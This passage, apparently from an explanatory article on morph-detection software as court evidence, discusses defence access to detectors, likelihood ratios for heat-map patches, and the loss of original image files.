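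Vendors may refuse to hand over the detector, to protect their business or to keep forgers from practising on it. The draft note to Rule 707 mentions research licences as one form of access. A court could also let the defence expert run the system under supervision on photos she chooses. She could include genuine photos of the traveller to see whether the red patch appears on those too.

An expert can measure the map's value as evidence the same way as the score's. Suppose the map's brightest patch is on the mouth in 60% of the morphs the detector flags and 60% of the genuine photos it flags. A patch on the mouth then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the flag. If the patch is on the mouth in only 20% of the flagged genuine photos, the ratio is 3, and a patch there triples the odds that the photo is a morph. An expert who has never measured these rates can still use the map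 to decide where to look, but she should base her testimony on any flaw she finds there.

None of this helps much if the original file is gone. Grossman told The Canadian Press that an image from social media has usually lost its metadata by the time it reaches a court, and that if somebody sues three years later, the original has probably disappeared. The traveller's lawyers are in a better position, because the passport's chip stores a digital copy of the photo, and the passport office may still have the photo submitted with the application.
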